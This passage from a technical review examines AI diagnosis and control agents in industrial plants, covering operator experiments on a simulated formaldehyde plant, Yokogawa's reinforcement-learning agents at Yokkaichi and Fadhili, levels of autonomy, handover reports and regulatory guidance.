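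When Kim instructed the models to weigh both sources, they abandoned fewer correct answers but ignored more corrections, and overall accuracy didn't improve. Increasing reasoning effort made four of the models more accurate on their own but didn't clearly close the gap to the specialist. The prompt described the specialist's diagnosis as "not itself physical evidence", which may have encouraged the models to discount it, so different wording might give a better result.

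The specialist classifier diagnosed 91% of the real faults correctly, but it also reported a fault in 14 of the 25 normal runs. These false alarms made up more than half of its 25 errors. It could be useful for diagnosis once something else has detected a problem, but it raised far too many false alarms to be a good detector itself. It had also learned from 50 labelled runs of each class, which few real plants could supply for a serious fault, whereas the language models had only descriptions of the faults and a reference for normal running.

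These results support a division of labour that Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, 2024) proposed for settings such as nuclear plants. A tool based on physical models makes the diagnosis, and the language model only explains it. Such an agent should display the tool's diagnosis unchanged and present any disagreement from the language model as a second opinion.

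Retrieved documents may help, but there is little evidence that they do. Kim describes two systems that use them. KDACL, from 2026, retrieves knowledge of how the process works and repeatedly checks its causal chains. The other combines maintenance records with knowledge of past failures. Tests of such systems mainly evaluate the complete system, its reports or its causal chains, so they don't show whether the language model improves on its best source. In Kim's experiments on bearings, models were less likely to drop a correct answer after bad advice when the prompt linked each vibration frequency to the part that would cause it. Grouping the Tennessee Eastman readings by subsystem had no such benefit. Models may therefore need evidence that distinguishes between faults more than they need additional text.

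Recent benchmarks for industrial agents test abilities other than naming the right cause. AssetOpsBench covers maintenance tasks, FactoryBench covers the interpretation of robot data, and FailureSensorIQ uses multiple-choice questions about which sensors reveal which failures. An agent could do well on all three and still identify the wrong part as the cause of an alert.

### A test in real plants

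For now, contribution charts can help narrow the search for a cause. They often rank the faulty signal among the first five or ten, provided the plant measures it, so their heading should be "unusual readings" rather than "cause". Causal tracing can represent a damper that no sensor measures, but its supporters have yet to show on a common set of faults that it finds such causes in time. Language models can suggest causes for faults with no past examples, but their suggestions need checking against the diagnostic tool the plant already trusts. The logistic regression's results support using simple models, although the AR detector, also a simple model, had the worst explanations in its test.

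A convincing comparison would use faults from working plants, each with a cause that someone confirmed at the equipment. For the coal mill, this means a record that a field operator found the damper half shut, not just an engineer's later opinion of the trends. The comparison would test each method twice, first with only the data available when the alert fired, then with the data available a few minutes later. Each method would have to put one cause first and list alternatives, but could instead report the cause as unknown.

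Engineers would compare each answer with the inspection record without knowing which method had produced it. They would count right causes, wrong causes and statements the data doesn't support, and include false alerts and faults the detector missed. Each method should also have to do better than an experienced operator looking at the trends, and better than a simple list of the most common faults on that machine.

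Such a test needs many more cases than the 11 in *FaultExplainer*. With 100 faults, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. A single plant is unlikely to have that many confirmed faults of one kind, so companies would have to pool their records.

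## Do explanations help operators decide better?

Only experiments with people can show whether explanations improve operators' decisions. An explanation can name the right cause and still make no difference if the operator would have found the fault anyway, misreads the message or has no time to look at it. It can also help without naming the cause, if it gets the operator to look at the right trend.

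Researchers can test whether an explanation improves decisions by giving it to some operators and not to others, then comparing how they deal with the same fault. It is easier to measure whether operators understand the explanation, and easiest to measure whether they like it, as the five operators at Boxberg did. But both are poor substitutes for the comparison, because operators may like or understand an explanation and still decide as they would have without it.

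### The formaldehyde plant experiment

Researchers in Turin and Dublin made such a comparison on a simulated plant that produces formaldehyde from methanol and air. The 92 volunteers, 56 men and 36 women, had an average age of 25, and most were master's students in chemical engineering (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Experiment data*). They had an hour of training, then worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each, with 80 possible alarms, some of them irrelevant. The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups of 23.

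| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not prioritised | on paper | no |
| 2 | prioritised by colour | on paper | no |
| 3 | prioritised by colour | on screen | no |
| 4 | prioritised by colour | on screen | yes |

In the first scenario, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank fails. Nitrogen stops flowing in while the pump keeps drawing methanol out, so the tank could implode unless someone sets the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply itself fails. The participant has to switch to a backup, which takes two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime. The third begins with a cooling fault that nobody can fix from the control room. A supervisor sends a field operator, and the participant has to keep the reactor from overheating until the repair is done. Only this last scenario includes an alarm flood (Amazu, Mietkiewicz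 and colleagues, 2025, *Managing the unexpected*).

The AI was the dynamic influence diagram described under the second view. A box on group 4's screen showed the fault, its possible consequences and the recommended actions. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning, then suggested a single value, which the box showed only if it fell within the diagram's recommended range. In the first scenario, the diagram recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, and the second program suggested 5.6.

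At least six papers draw on these sessions, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation. They also differ on small points. If the four groups were equal, the last two would total 46 people, but one paper gives the total as 47 and another as 48. Two of the researchers worked for Hugin Expert, which makes the software that runs the influence diagram.

### Faster reactions

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared participants who had the AI (apparently group 4) with participants who didn't (apparently group 3). Reaction time is the time until the participant switches the affected control from automatic to manual. In the first two scenarios, response time is the time until the participant sets the correct flow or switches to the backup. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the AI had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below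 0.05 as significant.

| Scenario and measure | Without AI (seconds) | With AI (seconds) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, reaction | 276 | 107 | under 0.01 |
| 1, response | 339 | 259 | 0.07 |
| 2, reaction | 267 | 63 | under 0.01 |
| 2, response | 361 | 155 | under 0.01 |
| 3, reaction | 190 | 117 | 0.14 |
| 3, response | 788 | 680 | 0.08 |

In the two tank scenarios, the AI group started to act about three minutes sooner on average, a large gain, but times varied widely. In the first scenario, the AI group's standard deviation was 131 seconds, larger than its mean of 107, so some participants must have reacted very late despite the advice.

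The results for the alarm flood are much weaker. Neither difference is significant, and the second may not favour the AI. In 2025, Amazu and colleagues replaced response time in this scenario with "survival time", which is how long the participant kept the reactor from overheating or shutting down, so longer is better. If the earlier analysis used the same measure, the AI group's 680 seconds was the worse result.

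Faster reactions also didn't clearly make the plant safer. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) ranked the outcomes from a safe state to a shutdown or an overheated reactor and found them nearly the same with and without the AI. One possible reason is that many participants didn't need the time the AI saved. In the first scenario, they had seven minutes from the first alarm, and those without AI took less than six minutes on average from the start of the fault. A fault that left only three minutes might have produced a clearer difference between the groups.

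The overall performance score can't show whether explanations help operators decide better, because it ranks people against each other. The fastest quarter to recover from the alarm counted as "optimal", the next quarter as "good" and everyone else as "poor". A group could therefore contain many "poor" performers who had all saved the tank.

Abbas and colleagues describe an earlier nuclear power experiment that also found benefits from advice. Hsieh and colleagues (2012) tested software that helps operators find the right procedure for an abnormal event. The 32 participants were graduate students with backgrounds like those of new operators. With the software, they made 25% fewer errors and decided in 25% less time. They also reported less mental workload, but the researchers didn't measure situation awareness.

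### Recommendations and explanations

These results show that a correct recommendation can save time. They say little about explanations, because nobody in the formaldehyde experiment received the recommendation without the reasons. Group 4 had several advantages over group 3 at once:

- The software could identify the fault before any alarm sounded.
- Its instructions contained only the steps needed at that moment, whereas the screen procedures also covered troubleshooting and evaluation.
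- Participants didn't have to find the right alarm in a list and open its procedure.
- They were given an exact number to enter.

Any of these could account for the three minutes. A participant could also have copied 5.6 into the box without reading why the flow was low, and would have scored as well as someone who understood the fault. Abbas and colleagues found that the AI group's settings were more accurate, but they measured accuracy as closeness to the value in the written procedure.

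One hint that the explanations mattered is that participants who rated the AI as more explainable tended to score higher on situation awareness. But Abbas and colleagues tested many pairs of measures, and they don't mention this one among those that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The link could also be partly circular, because one of the awareness questions for the AI group was whether the suggestion and its reason were clear.

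### Workload

Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the AI noticeably reduced workload, but their figures barely support this. After each scenario, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The overall index didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.59 or 0.21, depending on the test). Only frustration was lower with the AI (p = 0.04 and 0.02), and neither p-value meets a cautious threshold of about 0.007 for seven comparisons on one questionnaire.

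Smartwatches recorded a lower average heart rate in the AI group, but this result was also borderline, and the researchers hadn't adjusted for differences between individuals. The AI may have made the work less frustrating. That has some value over a 12-hour shift, but it doesn't mean that the operator has more attention to spare.

### Situation awareness

The researchers measured situation awareness in two ways, with conflicting results. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate themselves after the event. The score is

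SART = U − (D − S)

where U is how well they understood the situation, D is how much attention it demanded and S is how much they had available. None of the ten ratings behind the score differed significantly between the groups.

In the other method, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), participants answer questions while they work. The AI group scored significantly lower on this measure. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that these participants relied too much on the system, while those who followed the slower procedures came to understand the situation better.

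This would be a serious cost, but the two groups didn't get the same questions. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, list them:

| Stage | Question without AI | Question with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling the alarm | which of two alarms to check first, and why | what the AI's message is about |
| Planning | why the alarm went off, and what the participant intends to do | what the AI suggested, and whether the action and the reason were clear |
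| After acting | what will now change in the plant, and why | the same |

The first two questions tested one group on the plant and the other on the AI's message. A participant could understand the tank perfectly and still summarize the message poorly.

The last question was the same for everyone, and the AI group did significantly worse on it too (p under 0.01). This is the best evidence in the experiment that advice can reduce awareness. After taking the right action, these participants were less able to say what it would do to the plant. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers questioned most participants at set times but the AI group straight after particular actions. They also scored the answers themselves, knowing which group each person was in. Even so, this result deserves more weight than the overall score.

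Eye tracking fits this result. During the critical alarms, people with the AI looked mostly at the suggestion box and the recommended number. They also opened fewer diagrams of the plant's sections, which Abbas and colleagues take as a sign that the AI had simplified the task. It could equally mean that people checked less. The paper reports lower awareness with the AI in its analysis, but higher awareness in its abstract and conclusion.

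Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend that operators use the AI when there is too little time for the normal procedures, and follow the procedures otherwise. This is sensible for learning the plant, but someone has to judge how much time is left, and that is one of the things operators most need the agent to tell them.

### Ratings and behaviour

Participants also rated the support they received from 1 to 5. The clearest result concerned alarm priorities rather than AI. In the first scenario, group 1 rated its unprioritised alarms 2.8 on average for showing which ones mattered, while the three groups with coloured priorities gave theirs averages between 4.3 and 4.4. The gap remained in the other two scenarios.

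Ratings of the written procedures were much closer. In the second scenario, paper procedures with prioritised alarms got the highest average, 4.6. Group 4 gave its screen procedures the lowest, 4.0, although the AI group acted fastest in that scenario. Not everyone in group 4 used those procedures, so the rating is weak evidence about the AI, but it shows that choosing a control room's tools by popularity would be misleading.

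Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that many participants in group 4 preferred the familiar procedures to the AI, and some turned to the AI only when they realised that time was short. Several didn't notice its suggestion straight away, which may account for some of the slow reactions.

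Other participants tried to follow the AI's instructions and the on-screen procedure together. The two overlapped, and participants sometimes thought they conflicted. They became confused, did worse, lost trust in the AI and stopped using it. Two correct sets of instructions can therefore be worse than one. A plant that adds an AI assistant should build its advice into the existing procedure, so that operators don't have to compare the two during an upset.

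Participants' trust in the AI didn't always match their use of it. In a comparison by Abbas and colleagues, one participant ignored the AI and failed, while another followed it and recovered faster. The one who failed gave the AI the higher trust score. The researchers suggest this person believed the advice would have worked, which is plausible but can't be checked from a single case.

### Over-reliance

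The experiment couldn't measure over-reliance as defined here, because the AI's advice was almost always right, and participants who followed it blindly would have looked the same as those who checked it. The AI's one clear mistake came in the second scenario, when it first gave the control valve as the cause, then checked again after ten seconds and identified the nitrogen supply.

In a real plant, an explanation is useful mainly when the agent is wrong. Suppose an agent gives correct advice on 90 out of 100 alerts, and an operator who sees no reasons follows it every time. The operator is then right 90 times. Suppose that when the agent adds its reasons, the operator corrects four of the ten mistakes but wrongly rejects five pieces of good advice. The operator is now right 90 + 4 − 5 = 89 times, one fewer than before. Explanations improve the total only if they help the operator correct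 more mistakes than they cause.

The two kinds of error may also have very different consequences. If rejecting good advice causes a ten-minute delay and following bad advice causes a fire, the operator with 89 right answers may be running the safer plant. Researchers therefore have to report the two kinds of error separately.

Explanations can also make mistakes harder to catch, as happened with the more transparent model in the experiment that Kotriwala and colleagues cite. Information overload is a likely reason, since people studying how a model works have less attention left to judge whether its answer makes sense. In the coal mill example, an operator might carefully compare the shares of pressure and air flow and fail to notice that the mill had been shut down for repairs.

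New operators may be most at risk, since they have little to check the advice against. Abbas and colleagues closely studied six members of the AI group. The one least familiar with the industry relied on the AI's suggestions and paid no attention to the screen procedures. The one most familiar with it used the procedures, but six people are too few to establish a pattern.

### Uncertainty, quick checks and detail on demand

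One answer to over-reliance is for the agent to show how sure it is, but this only works if its confidence figures are accurate. Of 50 alerts marked 80%, about 40 should turn out to be right, and engineers can check this against the maintenance records. The display matters too, since some of the Swedish operators misread an uncertainty band. Naming the alternative may be clearer: "Probably the damper (80%). If the damper is open, suspect wet coal." This also tells the operator how to act on the uncertainty, though designers would still need to test the wording on operators.

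A second answer is to give operators reasons they can check quickly. The formaldehyde system had such a reason available because it detected faults through contradictions between readings. In the first scenario, the nitrogen control was on automatic, which normally gives a flow of about 4 cubic metres an hour, but the actual flow was far lower. An operator can check both facts at a glance. The system's choice of action, by contrast, depended on probabilities and costs, including an estimated million dollars for a tank explosion, and nobody could verify that calculation during an upset.

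A quick check would confirm that the nitrogen flow had failed, but not whether the fault was in the controller or the nitrogen supply, because both faults produce the same contradiction. This is why the software got the second scenario wrong at first. To tell the two apart, the operator would have to set the flow by hand and see whether it recovered.

A third answer is to keep the first message short and let the operator ask for more. Mietkiewicz and colleagues write that their influence diagram could also show how close the plant is to an alarm limit, when an event might occur and how likely it is, but they warn that showing everything would overwhelm the operator. They also propose a "What If" display, on which an operator could see the expected result of an action before taking it. This might restore some of the understanding that the AI group lacked, because they were weak at predicting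 the effects of actions they had just taken. Using the display would take time, however, so it suits slow faults best.

### Reading during an alarm flood

All three remedies add something to read or look at, and there is little data on how long this takes. The formaldehyde experiment gives an upper limit for one short recommendation. In the second scenario, the AI group took its first action an average of 63 seconds after the fault began. In that time, the software detected the fault and the participant noticed the message, read it, decided and acted. The published eye-tracking data could show how much of that time participants spent reading, at least for those with recordings.

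Reading speed gives a rough estimate of how much an operator can read during an alarm flood. An adult reads ordinary text at roughly 240 words a minute, or four words a second. An operator also has to investigate, decide, act and check the result, so the last column is based on the assumption that reading gets a fifth of the time.

| Situation | Time per alarm | Words, if the operator only reads | Words, with a fifth of the time |
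|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm in ten minutes | 10 minutes | 2,400 | 480 |
| Flood threshold, ten in ten minutes | 60 seconds | 240 | 48 |
| Toledo refinery, 12-hour average | 12 seconds | 47 | 9 |
| Milford Haven, last 11 minutes | 2.4 seconds | 10 | 2 |

The language-model message about the coal mill takes about 20 seconds to read. Operators easily have time for that in steady operation, but not at the flood threshold. At the Toledo rate, they have time to read only a location and an action. At the Milford Haven rate, alarms arrive too fast for a separate message about each one to work, however good the explanations are. The agent would have to replace hundreds of alarms with a single correct message.

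The third scenario shows how hard this would be. Abbas and colleagues report that the AI group's accuracy fell and its workload score rose during the alarm flood. The software recommended a reactor cooling temperature that kept swinging up and down, and people couldn't follow it precisely. Advice has to change slowly enough for someone to carry it out, and a better explanation won't help if the process needs faster corrections.

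Participants also struggled to ignore irrelevant alarms. The supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none did so exclusively. An agent giving the same advice would probably have no more success while the other alarms kept sounding. Suppressing or grouping those alarms would help the operator more than explaining why they don't matter.

An agent might at least recognise when an operator is overloaded. Abbas and colleagues trained a statistical model on the plant's readings, its alarms and each participant's actions. In the third scenario, it predicted who would fail with a reported accuracy of 95.8%. An agent could respond to such a warning by cutting its messages to a single instruction. But the training data came from students on one simulator, so the model might misjudge an experienced operator who handles trouble differently.

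### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would use trained operators on a simulator of their own plant. Every group would get the same alerts at the same moment, and the groups would differ only in what came with them:

1. the alert alone
2. the alert and a recommended action
3. the alert, the action and one reason that the operator can check quickly
4. the alert, the action and a full explanation

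Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of advice. Comparing the second with the third and fourth would show what explanations add, which the formaldehyde experiment couldn't show. Some scenarios would be slow faults and others alarm floods. Everyone would answer the same questions about the plant, and the people scoring the answers wouldn't know what each participant had seen.

The advice would sometimes have to be wrong, and operators would not be warned when it was. Some mistakes should be obvious, such as naming equipment that is shut down, and others plausible, such as blaming wet coal when a damper has slipped. The researchers would count how often operators followed bad advice and rejected good advice, and record how long operators took and the state in which they left the plant.

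The main difficulty in studying how operators handle bad advice is that a good agent rarely gives it. If half the advice were wrong, operators would soon stop trusting it, and the results wouldn't apply to a good agent. If 10% were wrong, an operator would need 20 scenarios to see two mistakes, or about five hours at 15 minutes each. Suppose a quick check reduced the share of bad advice that operators follow from 50% to 30%. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 93 decisions on bad advice in each group to have a good chance of detecting this. At two decisions per operator, that means at least 47 operators per group, and probably more, because two decisions by the same person tend to be alike.

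Comparing only the second and third groups would therefore take about 94 operators, roughly as many people as the formaldehyde experiment had in total. Few plants employ that many control room operators, but several companies could run the same scenarios in their existing simulator training and combine the results.

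## Should agents act on the plant, and what must they report when they do?

An operator can refuse an agent's bad advice, but when the agent moves a valve itself, the operator can only notice a mistake afterwards and try to reverse it. Whether a plant should let an agent act this way depends largely on how quickly the process can become unsafe and how well the operator can take over.

### Three positions

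The most cautious position is that agents should only advise. All five operators interviewed at Boxberg held this view, and in 2021 Kotriwala and colleagues expected most industrial machine learning to work this way. The main advantage is that a person who knows something the sensors don't measure can reject the advice. But an agent that adjusted a valve once a minute would need 50,400 approvals in 35 days. Nobody could think about each one, so the operator would end up copying numbers into a screen. Advice suits decisions that come up a few times a shift, such as whether to cut the feed to a coal mill that may be filling up.

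Other engineers would let an agent act within limits while an operator supervises. For example, the agent might be allowed to change the coal feed by up to 5% in either direction. This limits the size of each mistake, but the effects of a small mistake can still accumulate. If a mill can grind 40 tonnes an hour and the agent feeds it 5% more than that, two tonnes of coal collect in the mill every hour.

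The most ambitious position is that the agent should run its section alone and call the operator when it can't cope. This appeals to companies that are losing experienced staff. Supervised agents may end up working this way too. Bainbridge pointed out that people can't watch a quiet screen for more than about half an hour, so a supervisor with nothing to do gradually becomes a fallback.

### A scale of autonomy and its paradox

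Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese supplier of control systems, distinguishes three roles for AI in control. The AI can propose target values to the operator, enter them itself, or set the valves directly. Adding a level below these for monitoring and one above for the operator as fallback gives a five-level scale.

| Level | What the agent does | What the operator does | On the coal mill |
|---|---|---|---|
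| 0 | reports on the plant | diagnoses and acts | The agent reports that pressure is too high for the air flow. |
| 1 | proposes a setpoint or valve position | decides and enters it | It proposes a lower coal feed. |
| 2 | enters setpoints for existing control loops | supervises | It lowers the feed setpoint, and the feeder's own controller does the rest. |
| 3 | sets valves and other equipment directly | supervises | It changes the feeder speed and the damper position. |
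| 4 | does the same, and decides when to give up | takes over when called | It runs the mill and calls the operator if the mill starts to block. |

Moving from level 2 to level 3 removes the ordinary control loop between the agent and the valve. At level 2, that loop can hold the last setpoint if the agent fails. At level 3, nothing adjusts the valve after a failure unless engineers have added a fallback.

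A plant's level of autonomy changes with its operating conditions. Gamer and colleagues, cited by Kotriwala and colleagues, point out that autonomy is highest in stable production and support is scarcest during upsets. An agent that acts on the plant could make this worse. If it learned only from stable production, it might raise a unit to level 4 in normal conditions and drop it to level 0 in an upset, so the operator's job would change most when there was least time to adjust. For many plants, a good level 1 agent for start-ups might be more useful than a level 4 agent for steady production.

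### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

Yokogawa has deployed agents that act on live plants. It trains them by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for each result and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. Yokogawa developed the algorithm, FKDPP, with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

The first plant was a chemical works at Yokkaichi in Japan, owned by JSR and later by ENEOS Materials. One of its distillation columns separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Two valves had to be adjusted to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, and rain and snow disturbed this balance. Neither ordinary control loops nor more advanced control software could maintain it, so operators set both valves by hand.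 This made the column a harder test than steady production, where automation already works well.

Yokogawa describes a staged introduction:

1. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information, and the agent learned to control the column there.
2. The companies checked the agent against past data, including what it would have done when problems occurred, and then against live data. They also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators entered the agent's valve positions by hand at this stage.
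3. The agent took direct control for 35 days from 17 January 2022. The existing interlocks stayed in place, and the companies had planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

On the scale above, the agent went from level 1 to level 3. Yokogawa reports that people only needed to monitor it and that all the product met its standards. In March 2023, after almost a year of testing, ENEOS Materials formally adopted the agent. According to the companies' own figures, the agent cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control, although outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C over the year (Yokogawa, 2023). The comparison covers the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving for the whole plant would be smaller.

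Their accounts also differ on how well the agent handled changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement says the same control model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. The later account says a new version, modified using plant data, started after a scheduled shutdown in April 2022. If both refer to the same shutdown, the agent may have needed more upkeep than the announcement suggests.

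In the later account, a member of the production team received several phone calls from operators during the 35 days asking whether they could stop the AI. The agent was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They couldn't tell whether these moves were clever or faulty, and they weren't sure they had the authority to intervene. Yokogawa's customer says they are now comfortable with the agent, and that people can learn new techniques by watching it. This comfort may come from familiarity as well as understanding, and familiarity would help less if the agent were wrong.

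Staff at the plant also said they weren't worried, because they could stop the AI and return to normal operation on the control system. But the control system had never been able to run these valves, so stopping the AI means returning to manual control, and one of them said a person can't operate both valves at once. After several years with the agent, some operators may also have little practice at manual control.

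### The gas plant at Fadhili

Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger application at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated agents control acid gas removal, in which a liquid amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Steam then drives these gases out so that the plant can reuse the amine. Too little amine or steam could leave impurities in the natural gas, while too much wastes energy.

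Yokogawa again trained the agents on a simulator and evaluated them before connecting them to the plant. It introduced them in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core of the process. The company gives these initial results:

- 10% to 15% less amine and steam
- around 5% less power
- a more stable process
- a "significant decrease" in manual intervention by operators

Yokogawa published these figures while a detailed evaluation was still under way. It gave no baseline or test period, so readers can't tell how much of the saving came from the agents.

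Yokogawa says it connected the agents to its control system to use the plant's existing safety functions. Engineer Live's *AI agency* makes the stronger claim that the safety and interlock functions "remained fully intact". That is the right arrangement, but a trade magazine's retelling is weak evidence that it was in place.

### What the operators see

Yokogawa has published little about what its agents tell operators. The 2022 announcement lists "explainable operation" among the algorithm's benefits but doesn't explain how it works. It names the software used for the operating screen and data recording but doesn't say what the screen displayed. The 2023 and 2025 announcements don't describe what information operators received either.

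The callers at Yokkaichi needed to know whether an odd-looking move by the agent was intentional, what the agent predicted would happen next, and when to start worrying. Operators at both plants may well have good displays, but outsiders can't judge whether the displays at Yokkaichi would have shown this.

Engineers could help explain an agent's behavior by publishing its reward function, the formula that scores each result. Takamitsu Matsubara, of the Nara institute, says designing this function is the key to reinforcement learning. It sets out what the agent is trying to achieve, and engineers can understand it even when they can't interpret the agent itself. An operator who knew how heavily the formula weighted steam against liquid level would have some idea of which one the agent would sacrifice if the two conflicted.

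### How to explain a controller's action

After an anomaly alert, the operator wants to know what is wrong with the plant, but if the agent moves a valve, the operator also wants to know why it did so. Attribution methods are better suited to this second question, which is about what influenced the agent's neural network. In tests by Fung and colleagues, attribution methods identified what had influenced a network more reliably than they identified the fault.

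In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined attribution with two other kinds of explanation. They trained an agent on a simulated system of four tanks, in which two pumps supply water and the upper tanks drain into the lower ones. The agent sets the pump voltages to keep the two lower tanks at their target levels. Each pump affects several tanks, so correcting one level can disturb another.

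At each step the agent receives a reward, which falls as the levels move away from their targets. It also loses a little for abrupt changes to the pumps. The agent tries to maximise the total

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The expected value of G after taking action a in state s is called Q(s, a).

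The value of γ determines how far ahead the agent looks. In the four-tank test, γ was 0.9 and each step lasted 20 seconds. A reward ten minutes later is 30 steps away, so it counts for 0.9³⁰, or about 4% of an immediate one. An agent with these settings would give almost no weight to a coal mill blockage half an hour away. Operators should know this horizon, because an agent can work exactly as designed and still ignore a problem that they can see coming.

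The software uses a version of SHAP to estimate how much each measurement contributed to the agent's action. In one example, the level error in tank 2 had the greatest influence on pump 1, and the error in tank 1 had the greatest influence on pump 2. Without this information, someone who expected each pump to respond mainly to the tank with the same number would have found the agent's behaviour baffling.

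**What outcome does the agent expect?** The software simulates forward from the present state and splits the expected reward by time and by purpose. In the example, the agent first focused on correcting tank 2 and then improved both levels together. An operator could compare that forecast with the actual tank levels.

**What would follow from the operator's own choice?** The software simulates the alternative and compares the results. The alternative can be a specific pump voltage, a different style of control such as "more conservative", or a different controller altogether. For a more conservative style, each new action moves only part of the way towards the one the agent chose:

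new action = previous new action + α × (agent's action − previous new action)

With α = 0.3, if the agent raises a pump from 2 to 5 volts and keeps it there, the conservative version goes to 2.9, then 3.5, then 4.0 volts.

One test resembles the situation at Yokkaichi. The level in tank 1 first moved in the wrong direction, which can look like a mistake. The researchers asked what would happen if the agent did the opposite. The level in tank 1 no longer moved the wrong way, but the level in tank 2 did so more strongly, and control was worse overall. An operator who saw this comparison would have a good reason to leave the agent alone.

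The same method could show whether an operator and an agent disagree about the plant or about priorities. Suppose an agent cuts the feed to the coal mill when the operator would have left it alone. With invented penalties for now, five minutes and ten minutes ahead, and γ = 0.9 for each five-minute step, the comparison might look like this:

| Penalty over the next ten minutes | Cut the feed | Leave the feed alone |
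|---|---|---|
| Differential pressure too high | 13.4 | 43.7 |
| Too little coal for the burners | 4.6 | 0 |
| Total | 18.0 | 43.7 |

The agent accepts a small shortage of coal to stop the pressure rising. The operator may agree with both forecasts but know that the boiler has no spare mill today. If a shortage mattered ten times as much, cutting the feed would have a penalty of 59.4, and leaving it alone would look better over those ten minutes. A list of the measurements that most influenced the agent wouldn't show that it and the operator disagreed about priorities.

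In *TalkToAgent*, a language model chooses which explanation to run. With a few examples in its instructions, GPT-4.1 chose correctly for 97.5% of 90 test questions, compared with 88.7% for the smallest model tested. When the model chooses wrongly, the operator gets a sound answer to a different question, so the display should show the question being answered. Comparing the agent with a different controller is riskier because the language model has to write that controller's program. Kim and colleagues added a second model to check the program and a third to help correct it, which reduced failures.

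They judged the quality of the explanations themselves and didn't test them on operators. The forecasts also need a simulator, which many plants don't have. Yokogawa's agents learned on simulators, so their plants could in principle use this method. But if engineers use the same simulator to train an agent and to explain its actions, the agent and the forecasts will share the simulator's errors. If the simulator doesn't model sticking valves, the agent will ignore them, and the simulator will still produce a confident forecast that the agent's action will work. The forecast is therefore most useful a few minutes later, when the operator can check it against the plant.

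### Handing back control

An agent needs to report most when it stops. The operator then takes over a process that somebody else has been running, often because something has gone wrong. For the coal mill, a handover report might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Current mode | The agent has stopped. The coal feed is on manual at 34 tonnes an hour. |
| Time left | About 12 minutes until the mill trips, if pressure keeps rising at this rate. |
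| Reason for giving up | Pressure kept rising after the agent cut the feed. It had predicted a fall. |
| Limits reached | The agent may not cut the feed any further, and the damper is almost fully open. |
| Recent actions | In 20 minutes it cut the feed from 40 to 34 tonnes an hour and opened the damper from 50% to 95%. |

The report should give the agent's mode first and keep it visible at all times, because an operator who thinks the agent is still in control may do nothing. It also has to state what the equipment will do next, since a valve that stays where the agent left it needs attention sooner than one that an ordinary control loop has taken over.

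The recent actions matter because an agent, like the mill's ordinary controller, can hide a fault by correcting its effects. The damper position shows how much the agent is correcting, so the agent should warn the operator well before the damper is fully open. The operator can still investigate calmly when the damper is 70% open, but at 95% the agent can correct very little more.

The time left should also determine when the agent hands over. Take the drum from the first section, which trips at 95% full. If the level is rising by three percentage points a minute, an agent that gives up at the 80% alarm leaves the operator five minutes. An operator who needs ten minutes should get control at

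95 − 3 × 10 = 65%

which is well before the alarm. If the level is rising by only half a point a minute, the agent can safely keep trying until 90%. A fixed handover limit would be too late in the first case and too early in the second. The calculation assumes that the level keeps rising at a steady rate, so a cautious agent would add a margin.

If a fault can take a process from normal to dangerous in a minute, there is no time to rely on the operator as the fallback, so the agent should put the plant into a safe state before it reports.

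### What the rules require

In voluntary guidance from December 2025, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate advise owners to limit AI's active control of a plant without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI does change the control logic, the agencies recommend using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person steps in. They also recommend setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They are stricter about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

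These recommendations favour letting agents act within limits and under supervision. They also allow for an operator to take over when the AI fails, but this works only if staff still have the manual skills to do so. The agencies warn that staff may lose these skills, and recommend training people to check the AI's output against other evidence, including their own senses.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, though the EU is phasing in its duties. As adopted in 2024, the Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The same applies to AI safety components of products that need an outside assessment under certain EU safety laws. An agent in a power station could qualify under the supply rule. Refineries and chemical works aren't covered by that rule, so an agent there would have to qualify under the product rule.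 An agent described as an energy optimiser could still be a safety component, because the Act's definition includes parts whose failure endangers people or property.

| Rule | Who receives the explanation | What they should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | operators | clear documentation of how the AI reaches its decisions |
| Joint guidance | the plant's owner, from the vendor | which AI features a product contains, and any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action |
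| Joint guidance | engineers, auditors and investigators | logs of the AI's inputs, outputs and times, recorded under its own identity |
| AI Act, Article 13 | the organisation using a high-risk system | enough information to interpret its output and use it properly, including its accuracy and limitations |
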